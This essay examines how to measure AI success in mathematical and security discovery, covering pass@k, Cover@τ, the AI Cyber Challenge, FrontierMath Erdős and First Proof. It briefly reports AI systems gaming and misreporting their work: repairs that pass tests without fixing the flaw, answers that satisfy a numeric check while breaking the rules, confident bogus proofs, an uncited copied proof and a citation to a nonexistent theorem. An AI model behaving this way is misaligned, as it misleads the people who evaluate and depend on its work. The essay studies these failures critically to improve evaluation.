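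At large k, pass^k heavily penalizes even occasional failures. A system that succeeded on 90% of attempts at every task would have a pass^100 of 0.003%, barely distinguishable from System F's. Pass^k is also an average over tasks, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out, so it can stay the same while a system improves on some tasks and gets worse on others.

Another option is to state the required reliability directly. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi and colleagues) defines Cover@τ as the share of tasks that a system solves with probability at least τ. System H has a Cover@τ of 50% at every threshold above zero. System F has 100% at thresholds up to 5% and 0% above that.

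Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). The weights are equal at k = 1, but thresholds below 5% get 99.4% of the weight at k = 100, which is why System F scores 99.4%. They also show that if one system's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high at every k. So a reversal like the one between H and F can happen only if their Cover@τ curves cross.

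Measuring Cover@τ takes many attempts per task. With only ten, System F would fail every time on 60% of the tasks, so its Cover@5% would appear to be 40% instead of 100%. It would also succeed at least twice on 9% of the tasks, where its success rate would appear to be 20% or more.

None of these measures comes with a margin of error. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) proposes Bayes@N, which starts with an assumption about a task's success rate (the prior) and updates it with the results of N attempts. The default prior is that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so after c successes the estimate is (c + 1)/(N + 2). Bayes@N also gives a 95% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability if the prior is right. One success in ten attempts gives an estimate of 16.7% and an interval from 2.3% to 41.3%.

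For a test with M tasks, Bayes@N averages the estimates. If mᵢ is the estimate for task i, the variance of the average is

σ² = [the sum of mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) over all tasks] / [M²(N + 3)]

and the 95% interval is roughly the average plus or minus 1.96σ. The table applies this to Systems H and F, assuming 100 tasks, 100 attempts at each, and exactly the expected number of successes.

| Measure | System H | System F |
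|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 5% |
| pass@100 | 50% | 99.4% |
| pass^2 | 50% | 0.25% |
| pass^100 | 50% | practically 0% |
| Cover@5% | 50% | 100% |
| Cover@20% | 50% | 0% |
| Bayes@100 | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 5.9% ± 0.5 |

The last figure for System F is wrong because its interval excludes the true success rate of 5%. The prior pulls the estimate for each of the 100 tasks towards 50%, and averaging doesn't remove this pull because it is in the same direction on every task. The pull matters most at low success rates, which are usual in AI discovery. Hariri and colleagues prove that it never changes the ranking of systems with equal numbers of attempts, and they give a conversion that centres the margin of error on the plain average. For System F, that gives 5.0% ± 0.5.

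They mainly advise against naming a winner until the data support one. In a simulation, they compared two sets of 30 weighted coins that came up heads 60.8% and 62.1% of the time on average. Ranking the two sets with 95% confidence took about 199 tosses of each coin. But Bayes@N is an estimate of pass@1 with a margin of error, so it gives System F no credit for being able to solve every task.

### When one success is enough

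There is a strong case for pass@k when checking is exact and takes almost no effort. If Lean accepts one proof out of 100, the user can delete the other 99 attempts without reading them. Success by luck still counts, since a factor of a large number is just as useful if a program guessed it. *τ-bench* recommends pass@k for discovering solutions that a good test can verify, such as code, and pass^k for work like customer service, where each failure affects somebody.

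Suppose an attempt costs $1, checking is free, and each solved task is worth $1,000. System H solves 50 of 100 tasks with one attempt at each, at $2 per solution, and further attempts add none. System F needs an average of 20 attempts, or $20, per solution, but it solves about 99 of the tasks with up to 100 attempts at each. After costs, System F earns about $97,000 and System H about $50,000, so pass@100 gives the right ranking for this user.

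If a person has to check every answer for $200, as in the earlier example, each solution from System H costs $402, and the system still earns about $30,000. Each solution from System F costs $4,020 and loses about $3,000. Pass@100 is the same as before, but a sensible user would now choose System H. In general, searching until the first success costs (g + c)/p on average, where g and c are the costs of generating and checking one answer.

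Errors in checking weaken the case further. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is the score a system would get if an oracle picked the best of its k answers. Suppose instead the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 10% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. The precision formula then applies, with the success rate per attempt as the base rate. System F's accepted answer would be right only 34% of the time, although its pass@100 is 99.4%. Allowing more attempts doesn't help, because the search stops at the first answer that passes.

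On a task that a system solves once in 1,000 attempts, the accepted answer is right only 1% of the time. Yet at large k, most of the increase in pass@k comes from such tasks.

A user could instead generate N answers and submit only the k most promising. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, analyse this case for tasks with a single correct answer and a scoring model that makes errors. They show that submitting the k highest-scoring answers can give worse results as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain wrong answers that the model scores too highly. Submitting the k most common answers can fail even if the scoring model is perfect, because k different wrong answers may each be more common than the right one.

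Their own method first discards rare answers and then submits the highest-scoring of the rest. Its worst-case performance doesn't decline as N grows, but this guarantee requires roughly 1/p answers or more. The possible loss from scoring errors grows in proportion to √(1/p). For the same scoring errors, that loss is about seven times as large on a task with a 0.1% success rate as on one of System F's tasks. The method also needs the right answer to recur in the pool, as numerical answers do, but two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely match word for word.

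## Experiments on tasks with known answers

When researchers already know the right answers, they can count a system's correct findings, misses and false alarms. They can also give the same tasks to a guesser to see how much of the system's score luck could explain.

### A list of common answers

Repeated attempts can make even a very weak model look capable. Brown and colleagues (2024) found that Pythia-160M, a tiny language model, solved 0.27% of the problems in MATH, a set of hard mathematics questions, with one attempt at each, and 57% with 10,000 attempts at each. Yona and colleagues measured how much of such gains could come from guessing.

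They took 128 of the MATH problems and compared three ways of producing up to 1,000 answers to each:

- sampling every answer from a model;
- listing the most common answers in the data set's training problems, starting with 2, 1 and 3, without looking at the question;
- taking the first ten answers from the model and the rest from the list.

The list alone solved 73% of the problems with 1,000 guesses. Yona and colleagues measured what a model added by dividing its lead over the list by the share of problems the list left unsolved. All eight Pythia models scored below zero, meaning they solved fewer problems than the list did. The largest was about 75 times the size of Pythia-160M.

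Stronger models did beat the list. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 97% of the problems in 1,000 attempts, including about 89% of those the list could not solve. But ten of its answers followed by 990 guesses from the list solved 91%. Replacing those guesses with 990 more attempts by the model therefore solved only about eight more of the 128 problems. Yona and colleagues conclude that models either know an answer or can do little better than informed guessing. That fits most of the data, though in a search for new results those eight problems might be the ones that matter.

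The second data set, EntityQuestions, consists of questions about facts on people, places and works. Given enough guesses, the list overtook all four models tested, from Google's Gemini and Gemma 2 families. The result depended on the type of question. The list did better on which position an athlete plays, where the training data had only 52 different answers, but the model did better on the names of people's children, where it had 9,608.

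The comparison favours the list in one respect, since it never repeats a guess and a model often does. A model that made 1,000 different guesses might have done better. But when Yona and colleagues read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model had reached the right answer, they found faulty reasoning in nine. In one, the model multiplied the wrong quantities, solved an equation incorrectly and still arrived at the right number of miles. By contrast, Brown and colleagues had found valid reasoning in more than 90% of 105 correct answers from a stronger model on easier problems.

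### Requiring more than one success

Another way to discount lucky guesses is to require a minimum success rate, as Cover@τ does. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and to five versions of that model trained further by reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and the successful responses become more likely.

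One of the test sets consisted of probability problems with only 30 different answers between them. The original model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but this is weak evidence of competence, because guessing at random among the 30 answers would solve 97% of the problems in 100 attempts.

On a harder version of the test, the original model also beat the models trained from it when all of them had many attempts. It kept that lead when Dragoi and colleagues counted only problems solved in at least 1% of attempts, but its score fell sharply at a threshold of 2.5%. The right threshold depends on the test. If a problem has 30 equally likely answers, a random guesser is right 3.3% of the time, so any threshold below that would still count every such problem as solved.

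Changing the threshold also changed which training method performed best. The table gives results on integration problems for the original model and three of the methods.

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least 20% of the time | Solved at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
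| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |

GRPO, a standard training method, leads on average accuracy and at the lower threshold. It falls behind PPO and KL-Cov, a method that tries to preserve variety in the model's output, at the higher threshold. In another group of tests, the original model solved 14.9% of problems at least 20% of the time but only 1.1% at least 80% of the time. After KL-Cov training, the figures were 33.6% and 23.3%, so the model reached the 80% level on more than two-thirds of the problems where it reached the 20% level.

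Hariri and colleagues tested Bayes@N on problems from three mathematics contests (AIME, HMMT and BrUMO) and found that its rankings of models stabilized after far fewer attempts than pass@k needed. A plain average of the same attempts produces the same ranking, so it would have stabilized just as quickly.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them succeed more often on problems they could already sometimes solve.

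*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued for the second view. It compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share the model could solve in 256 attempts declined.

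Guessing could produce the same pattern, since a model with more varied output makes more different guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of AIME problems in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in less than 5% of its attempts. In a set of school-level problems, the original model solved 25 this rarely, and it had at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25 this rarely, with at least one sound solution for 23. On AIME, the original model had a sound solution for five of six such problems, excluding a seventh that was ambiguous, and the trained model had one for four of six.

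These checks make pure luck an unlikely explanation, although the AIME samples are very small. The original models also overtook the trained ones on programming tasks, which is stronger evidence because a program that passes a full set of tests is hard to write by accident. Yue and colleagues found that another form of training, distillation, did raise scores at every number of attempts. In distillation, a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model.

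They also suggested that reinforcement learning might achieve more if models could interact with an environment. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, then gave both the original and the trained model 64 attempts at each of 300 problems.

| Problems (100 of each) | Original solved | Trained solved | Gained | Lost |
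|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

A question of the last type might ask for the nationality of a film's director, which requires first finding out who directed the film. On these questions the trained model did slightly worse with one attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%, and did better only with more attempts. Yue and colleagues saw the reverse in mathematics.

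Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability when a task requires a chain of searches, but their numbers are too small to support this firmly. After training, five questions of this type were gained and one was lost. A split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time if training made no difference. The other type of search question had the same gains and losses, so the combined result is ten gained and two lost. A split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time if training made no difference, which is some evidence that training with tools helps, but there is no evidence that it helps more with chained searches.

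The original model could also have a success rate as high as 4.6% on a problem it failed 64 times. Zhai and colleagues' own analysis suggests that training mainly shifted the model towards search strategies it already used, and that shift is hard to distinguish from making rare successes more common.

More recent work on mathematics tracks individual problems, because totals can hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that during training a model began to solve some problems it had initially failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving a larger number. Some of these changes must be due to chance. A model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem will solve it within 256 attempts 54% of the time, so two runs of the same model would give different results about half the time. The result of a second experiment in the paper is less likely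 to be explained by chance. When training used only problems that the model had initially failed, its score at 256 attempts rose above the original model's on difficult tests.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) again found that the original model matched or overtook one trained with GRPO as attempts increased. With a modified version of the training, the model lost 2.8% of problems and gained 6.3%. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found therefore seems common with standard training in mathematics, but avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the change in pass@256 together with pass@1, so that an improvement in one cannot hide a decline in the other.

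More frequent successes are valuable to someone paying for a search, even if they involve no new ability. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 10% cuts the expected cost of a solution by a factor of 100, and can also lead to a solution that no one would otherwise have found.

### One kernel flaw and 100 runs

A useful test of AI in security work has to count false alarms, because they take up an engineer's time. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem wastes little time when the evaluator has the answer key.

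In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on one flaw that Heelan had already found by hand in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaw meant that the program could go on using a piece of memory after releasing it. Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code containing the flaw, taken from ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan told the model to look for flaws of that type and to prefer reporting nothing over reporting a false one, then ran it 100 times.

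The model found the flaw in eight runs, concluded in 66 that the code had no bug, and raised 28 false alarms. (The counts add up to 102, and Heelan doesn't explain the extra two.) About 22% of its bug reports were therefore right. At a rate of eight hits per 100 runs, 28 runs would have given a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once and produced about eight false alarms.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan described o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but if the two models were equally good, chance would still produce a gap as large as eight runs to three about one time in five. All three models are long out of date, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

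Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering all the commands that ksmbd handles. o3 found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. But while reading the other reports, Heelan noticed one that described a similar flaw, which turned out to be real and previously unknown. An automatic grader that checked only for the original flaw would have marked it as a false alarm. The list of known flaws in real software is rarely complete, so false alarm counts can be too high unless someone reads the reports.

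Heelan put the ratio of useful to useless reports at about 1 to 50 in the larger experiment. The post gives no results for a corrected version of the code, which would have shown how often the model reports a flaw when there is none.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a much larger test in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final in August 2025, systems from seven teams had about 143 hours to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws. Eight of the 48 projects that counted towards the score had no planted flaw.

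DARPA (2023) had announced early on that it would penalize systems for "spamming guesses". The rule appears in AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). A team's points on each project are multiplied by

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions that are accurate. A proof that a flaw exists earned up to 2 points and a working repair up to 6. Both lost value with time, down to half.

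| Accurate share of submissions | Share of points kept |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 34.4% |
| 0.5% | 2.0% |

Under this rule, System A from the opening example, with ten hits in 12 reports, would keep 99.9% of its points, while System B, with ten hits in 2,000, would keep 2%.

The fourth power keeps the penalty for moderate guessing small. Suppose a team has ten accurate submissions on a project, worth 2 points each, and adds ten guesses. If all the guesses are wrong, its score falls from 20 to 18.75. If just one is right, its score rises to 21.1. If the rule had deducted as much for a wrong answer as it gave for a right one, those nine wrong guesses and one right one would have lowered the score by 16 points. DARPA's rule deters a flood of guesses, but a team can still raise its score by adding guesses that are mostly wrong.

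A second proof of the same flaw didn't count as inaccurate, and neither did a repair that failed the tests of whether the software still worked. Teams could run a proof before submitting it to see if it crashed the program. Repairs were harder to check in advance, and most of the penalties for inaccuracy seem to have come from them.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition's records in *SoK* and found that the penalty changed the final ranking. Without it, Theori would have come second with 227.0 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 220.0. Theori lost 16.3 points to the penalty and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, so Trail of Bits took second place and a prize of $3 million instead of $1.5 million. Only 31.7% of Theori's repairs were correct, and the wrong ones came mostly in bursts on one or two projects.

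Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). These totals count a flaw if any of the seven systems found it, so each system may have done worse on its own. The scores also depended on which systems kept running. The Trail of Bits and Theori systems both stopped partway through, and Team Atlanta, which won with 392.8 points, built most of its lead after that.

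To find out how hard the flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to software until something crashes. It found 34 of the 63 flaws without any language model, including 75% of those in C code but only 17% of those in Java. Zhang and colleagues gave it advantages that the teams lacked, by pointing it only at the parts of the software that contained flaws and counting a flaw as found if any of three runs found it. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which are better evidence of skill than the total of 54. Zhang and colleagues give language models most of the credit for those 22.

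The organizers also sent the teams 13 bug reports, eight true and five false, and asked them to say which were which. 42-b3yond-6ug judged ten correctly and Shellphish judged nine. Calling every report true would have scored eight. Trail of Bits answered only when it had a matching crash as evidence, and it judged one report, correctly.

Even when a flaw is known, automatic tests can pass incorrect repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general programming agent, proof of each of the 63 flaws and asked it for repairs. It produced a repair that passed every automatic test for 53 flaws, but two people checked the repairs by hand and found a correct one for only 33 of these. Some of the other repairs stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and some changed what the software did.

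### Leaked answers and planted flaws

If a model saw the answers to a test during training, it can succeed every time and explain its answers convincingly, and neither a guessing baseline nor a high reliability threshold would reveal this. Dragoi and colleagues therefore avoided popular mathematics sets and used new problems generated by a program. The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge wrote most of the flaws by hand, drawing on old ones without copying them. Heelan used a flaw from his own recent audit.

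New tasks can still contain clues that real ones don't. In some of the challenges in DARPA's final, the systems had to examine a recent change to a program. According to Zhang and colleagues, the changes with a planted flaw ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without one ranged from about 3,200 to over a million. A script that only counted lines could have told them apart. There is no sign that any team did this, and the rules forbade exploiting the scoring, but a model trained on many such examples could pick up a clue like this without anyone intending it.

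The organizers also chose how hard the flaws were. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the C flaws were made easy to find to test repairs and the handling of duplicate reports. An 86% success rate on that mixture doesn't mean that the same systems would find 86% of the flaws in ordinary software. The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted (DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25), but nobody knows how many they missed.

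Precision carries over even less well, because whoever builds the test sets the base rate. If a detector flags 80% of flawed functions and 5% of sound ones, 94% of its reports are correct when half the functions tested are flawed, but only 7% are correct when one in 200 is flawed.

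## Trials on open mathematical problems chosen in advance

A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. But the public often hears of an open problem only after a system has solved it, which makes it easy to present only the successes. To remove this source of luck, researchers can choose the problems in advance, give every system the same budget and report every failure.

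### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their trial, FrontierMath Erdős, to avoid the omissions that Tao had criticized in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. The models work without human guidance in published software. Because the problems are open, a model has no complete solution to copy, although it may still combine published ideas. The trial also gives every model the same problems, because Adamczewski and Bloom considered the lack of such comparisons another shortcoming.

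Bloom chose conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person resolved them, and set no upper limit on difficulty. The choice reflects personal taste, and the conjectures are not fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), so one new idea could settle several of them. Another problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the list has a separate conjecture for each value. Proving the right one would settle all three and raise the share of conjectures settled by 4.4 percentage points.

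Each model had Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Besides the $300 budget, it had a 72-hour limit per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra disproved Problem 74 for $218 and proved Problem 126 for $247. Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) ran out of budget on every conjecture.

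OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom measured its spending using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half the actual ones. Attempts that ran to the spending limit therefore cost $545 to $572 each. One attempt disproved Problem 1, which would have raised the count to three, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out because its actual cost, $405, was over the limit.

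Two successes out of 68 is 2.9%, but the underlying success rate on similar conjectures could be from about 0.4% to 10% (at 95% confidence). A score of two against zero is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is the better model. If two models are equally good and each of two conjectures is solved by only one of them, there is a 50% chance that the same model solved both.

Requiring proofs in Lean may also lower scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relies on.

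### What the repeated attempts add

GPT-6 Astra's further attempts had larger budgets and some changes to the set-up. The table covers all its completed attempts at these conjectures, including those in the main run. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each success rate, assuming every attempt had the same chance of success.

| Conjecture | Successes | Cost of each success | Possible success rate |
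|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 54–100% |
| Problem 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 40–100% |
| Problem 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 7–93% |
| Problem 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1–91% |
| Problem 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1–91% |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none | 0–1.7% on average |

Problems 74 and 126 are the best evidence of reliability. Each of the ten successes cost less than $300, so another attempt under the original rules would probably succeed. The problems may have been chosen for repeats because they were solved in the main run. Excluding the main run leaves five successes in five attempts on Problem 74 and three in three on Problem 126, which still put the success rates above 48% and 29%, respectively.

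These records are also better evidence than the main scores are that GPT-6 Astra is stronger than the other models, at least on these two conjectures. The other four models each failed once on each conjecture. If all five models were equally good at Problem 74, there would be less than a 1% chance that GPT-6 Astra's five further attempts all succeeded while the other models' four all failed. The corresponding chance for Problem 126 is about 3%.

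Two of the four attempts at Problem 1 succeeded, but both cost more than $300, so none succeeded within the original budget. The successes on Problems 548 and 571 also cost more than $300. If every attempt had stopped at $300, the extra attempts would have succeeded on no conjectures beyond the original two, although a model that knew it had less money might have worked differently.

A success rate of 33% is probably too high an estimate for Problems 548 and 571, even though each had one success in three attempts, because they stand out only for having had a success. Together with the 56 unsolved conjectures, they make a group of 58 with two successes in 178 attempts, or 1.1%. If GPT-6 Astra had a 1.1% chance on every attempt at any of the 58, it would solve about two of them on average, and each of those two would probably show one success in about three attempts. It is impossible to tell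 from these data whether this is the case or whether the real success rate is a third on two conjectures and zero on the rest.

The 172 failures are weak evidence about any one conjecture, since three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. They are more informative together. If just two of the 56 had a success rate of 50%, there would be only a 1.6% chance of all three attempts at each failing. So hardly any of the others can be as easy for this model as Problem 74.

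### $10,000 or $44,000 per solution

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that resolving one of these conjectures costs roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by a success rate of 3%. But their attempts with GPT-6 Astra cost over $220,000 in total and resolved five conjectures, or about $44,000 per conjecture.

Part of the gap could be chance. The lower estimate rests on only two successes, so it could be anything from about $3,000 to $84,000. Solving the same conjectures repeatedly explains very little of the gap, because the 14 successful attempts together cost $4,566, about 2% of the money. Nearly all the rest went on failures, many with budgets well above $300. The average over all completed attempts was about $1,100.

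The $10,000 per solution is an average over a list of 68 conjectures, only two of which GPT-6 Astra could solve cheaply. Nobody can keep buying solutions at that price, because running the same list again for $20,000 would probably solve only Problems 74 and 126 again. Solving the three additional conjectures cost about $200,000, or $67,000 each.

Neither figure includes the cost of the models that solved nothing. Someone who ran all five because they didn't know which to use would have paid about $100,000 for the same two results.

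### Why a checked proof can't be a blind guess

Anyone can guess whether a conjecture is true and be right about half the time, but a correct guess earns no credit in the trial. Suppose a proof requires only 50 choices, with ten plausible options for each. A blind guesser would get them all right once in 10^50 tries. A billion tries a second since the Big Bang would come to only about 4 × 10^26. Lean makes the search easier by flagging invalid steps, which a guesser could then correct one at a time. But it doesn't flag valid steps that lead nowhere, and a guesser would mostly produce those.

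A single counterexample disproves a conjecture about all graphs (networks of points joined by lines), and a guesser might find one by trying the usual small graphs. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave each up to three attempts, with a stronger OpenAI model each time. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. In the first two rounds, about 60% of the counterexamples that passed a model's review were objects that a specialist would routinely try, such as a ring of five points or, for one conjecture in number theory, a group with a single element. Some probably worked only because whoever posed the conjecture had forgotten to state a condition.

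That experiment also suggests how much the choice of targets matters. A fresh copy of the same model approved 84% of the proposed resolutions, or about 105 of the 200 conjectures. No expert checked them, and the copy may miss the same errors as the original. But even if half of the approved resolutions are wrong or don't address the intended question, the success rate would be 26%, about nine times GPT-6 Astra's rate on Bloom's list. The median cost was under $2 per attempt.

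A hard-looking list can contain easy targets too. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962. It concerns trees, which are connected graphs without loops, and holds that a graph on n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree on k points. Adamczewski and Bloom call GPT-6 Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It works by counting:

1. Take every ordering of the graph's n points, and count the positions in it whose point has an edge to the first point. If the graph has m edges, the total over all orderings is 2m(n − 1)!.
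2. Show by induction that this total is at most (k − 2)n! if the graph does not contain the tree.
3. Combine the two. A graph without the tree has at most (k − 2)n/2 edges, so any graph with more edges must contain it.

The proof is short, but mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for decades and proved many special cases without finding it. Problem 126 may have been easier, since GPT-6 Astra's four proofs of it use three distinct arguments, all elementary and fairly short. But finding three arguments makes it unlikely that the model was repeating one obscure published proof. Bloom considers the proof of Problem 571 the hardest of the five and expects mathematicians to need time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

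According to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. At least a quarter of the list was therefore within reach two months after the trial. The targets may have been easier than they looked, or the systems may have improved. Without the number of attempts, we can't calculate a success rate.

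Future models may also be trained on the solutions. Dropping any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends, and comparing all models on the rest, would address this. If all 17 solved conjectures were dropped, 51 would remain and GPT-6 Astra's score in the main run would fall from two to zero.

### First Proof

The First Proof project uses problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. The solutions are therefore very unlikely to be in a model's training data, and every problem is known to be solvable. For the first round, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research and gave the public a week to try them. *First Proof* (2026) set no formal grading scheme and described ten questions as too few for a benchmark.

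Few of the models' answers acknowledged failure. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, said a model produces a confident solution in about 90% of cases, according to *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026). Daniel Litt, a mathematician outside the project, looked at many of the circulating proofs and found most of them bogus. One problem had a partial solution on an archived copy of its author's website.

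OpenAI and Google posted answers to all ten problems. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that about five of OpenAI's answers and six of Google's appeared to be right, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together, the two companies solved perhaps eight problems, at least in part. The best public models had solved two in the organizers' own tests.

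OpenAI's result had several of the weaknesses on Tao's list. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising and, for some problems, chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI also initially believed its proof for Problem 2 was probably right, but withdrew that judgement after experts examined it.

For the second round, the organizers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work. Contributors had first tried their problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes, which removed some easy problems, and those models solved none of the ten that the organizers used.

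Thirty referees graded 39 submissions, with two or three referees per submission, without knowing which system had written each one. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without a second review. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade.

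Some of those passes involved more originality than others. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a published proof of a closely related result, and one of the three copied parts of that proof almost line by line without citing it. On Problem 5, one system found an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4. One system cited a theorem that would have settled the problem, attributing it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem.

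Human referees are also less consistent than a proof checker. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test from these reports, excluding one error-prone system and keeping only proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of about 30 proofs, 13 flawed and three correct.

In the third round, in October 2026, referees could give negative scores, so that a system would do better to submit nothing than a wrong proof. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes, this makes the burden of reading incorrect proofs part of the evaluation. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the number of correct solutions for each system:

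| System | Submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (a harness that mainly uses OpenAI models) | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean (a harness using OpenAI models) | 10 | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5) | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize (a harness for the open-weight model Kimi K3) | 10 | 0 |

Siege declined half the problems, and was the only system to decline many, but 60% of its submissions were correct, compared with 70% of GPT-6 Astra's. That difference means little with so few problems, though it does show that declining half of them does not guarantee higher precision.

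First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second round. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed, and a rise of two out of ten could easily be chance in any case. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36, or about $5 per correct solution. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra but cost $1,888.

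The same model had resolved only two of Bloom's 68 conjectures, with up to $300 for each conjecture. First Proof didn't require Lean, and each of its problems had a known proof of at most 12 pages. A score on either list therefore depends as much on the problems as on the model.

### Open problems with other kinds of checks

Some trials need neither referees nor Lean because they use problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a computer to check. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 such problems under the name HorizonMath. Some require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate. Others require a construction that beats the best published one, or an object that nobody has yet found.

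The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, solved 13 of the 113 problems, or 11.5%. Seven of those 13 were among ten problems with known solutions that Wang and colleagues had included for calibration. The model solved six of the 103 open problems, or 5.8%.

A program can check a construction exactly, but comparing numbers can't prove a formula. A formula usually has to match the reference value to 20 digits, of which the model is given at most five. A wrong formula that fits those five would match the other 15 by chance about once in 10^15 tries, so luck is less of a worry than an answer that computes the number by brute force and presents the result as a formula. Wang and colleagues use a language model to screen out such answers, and concede that it can wrongly accept or reject an answer. One version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave 50 answers that passed the numerical check but broke the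 rules. Without the screening, that version would have received credit for at least 44% of the problems.

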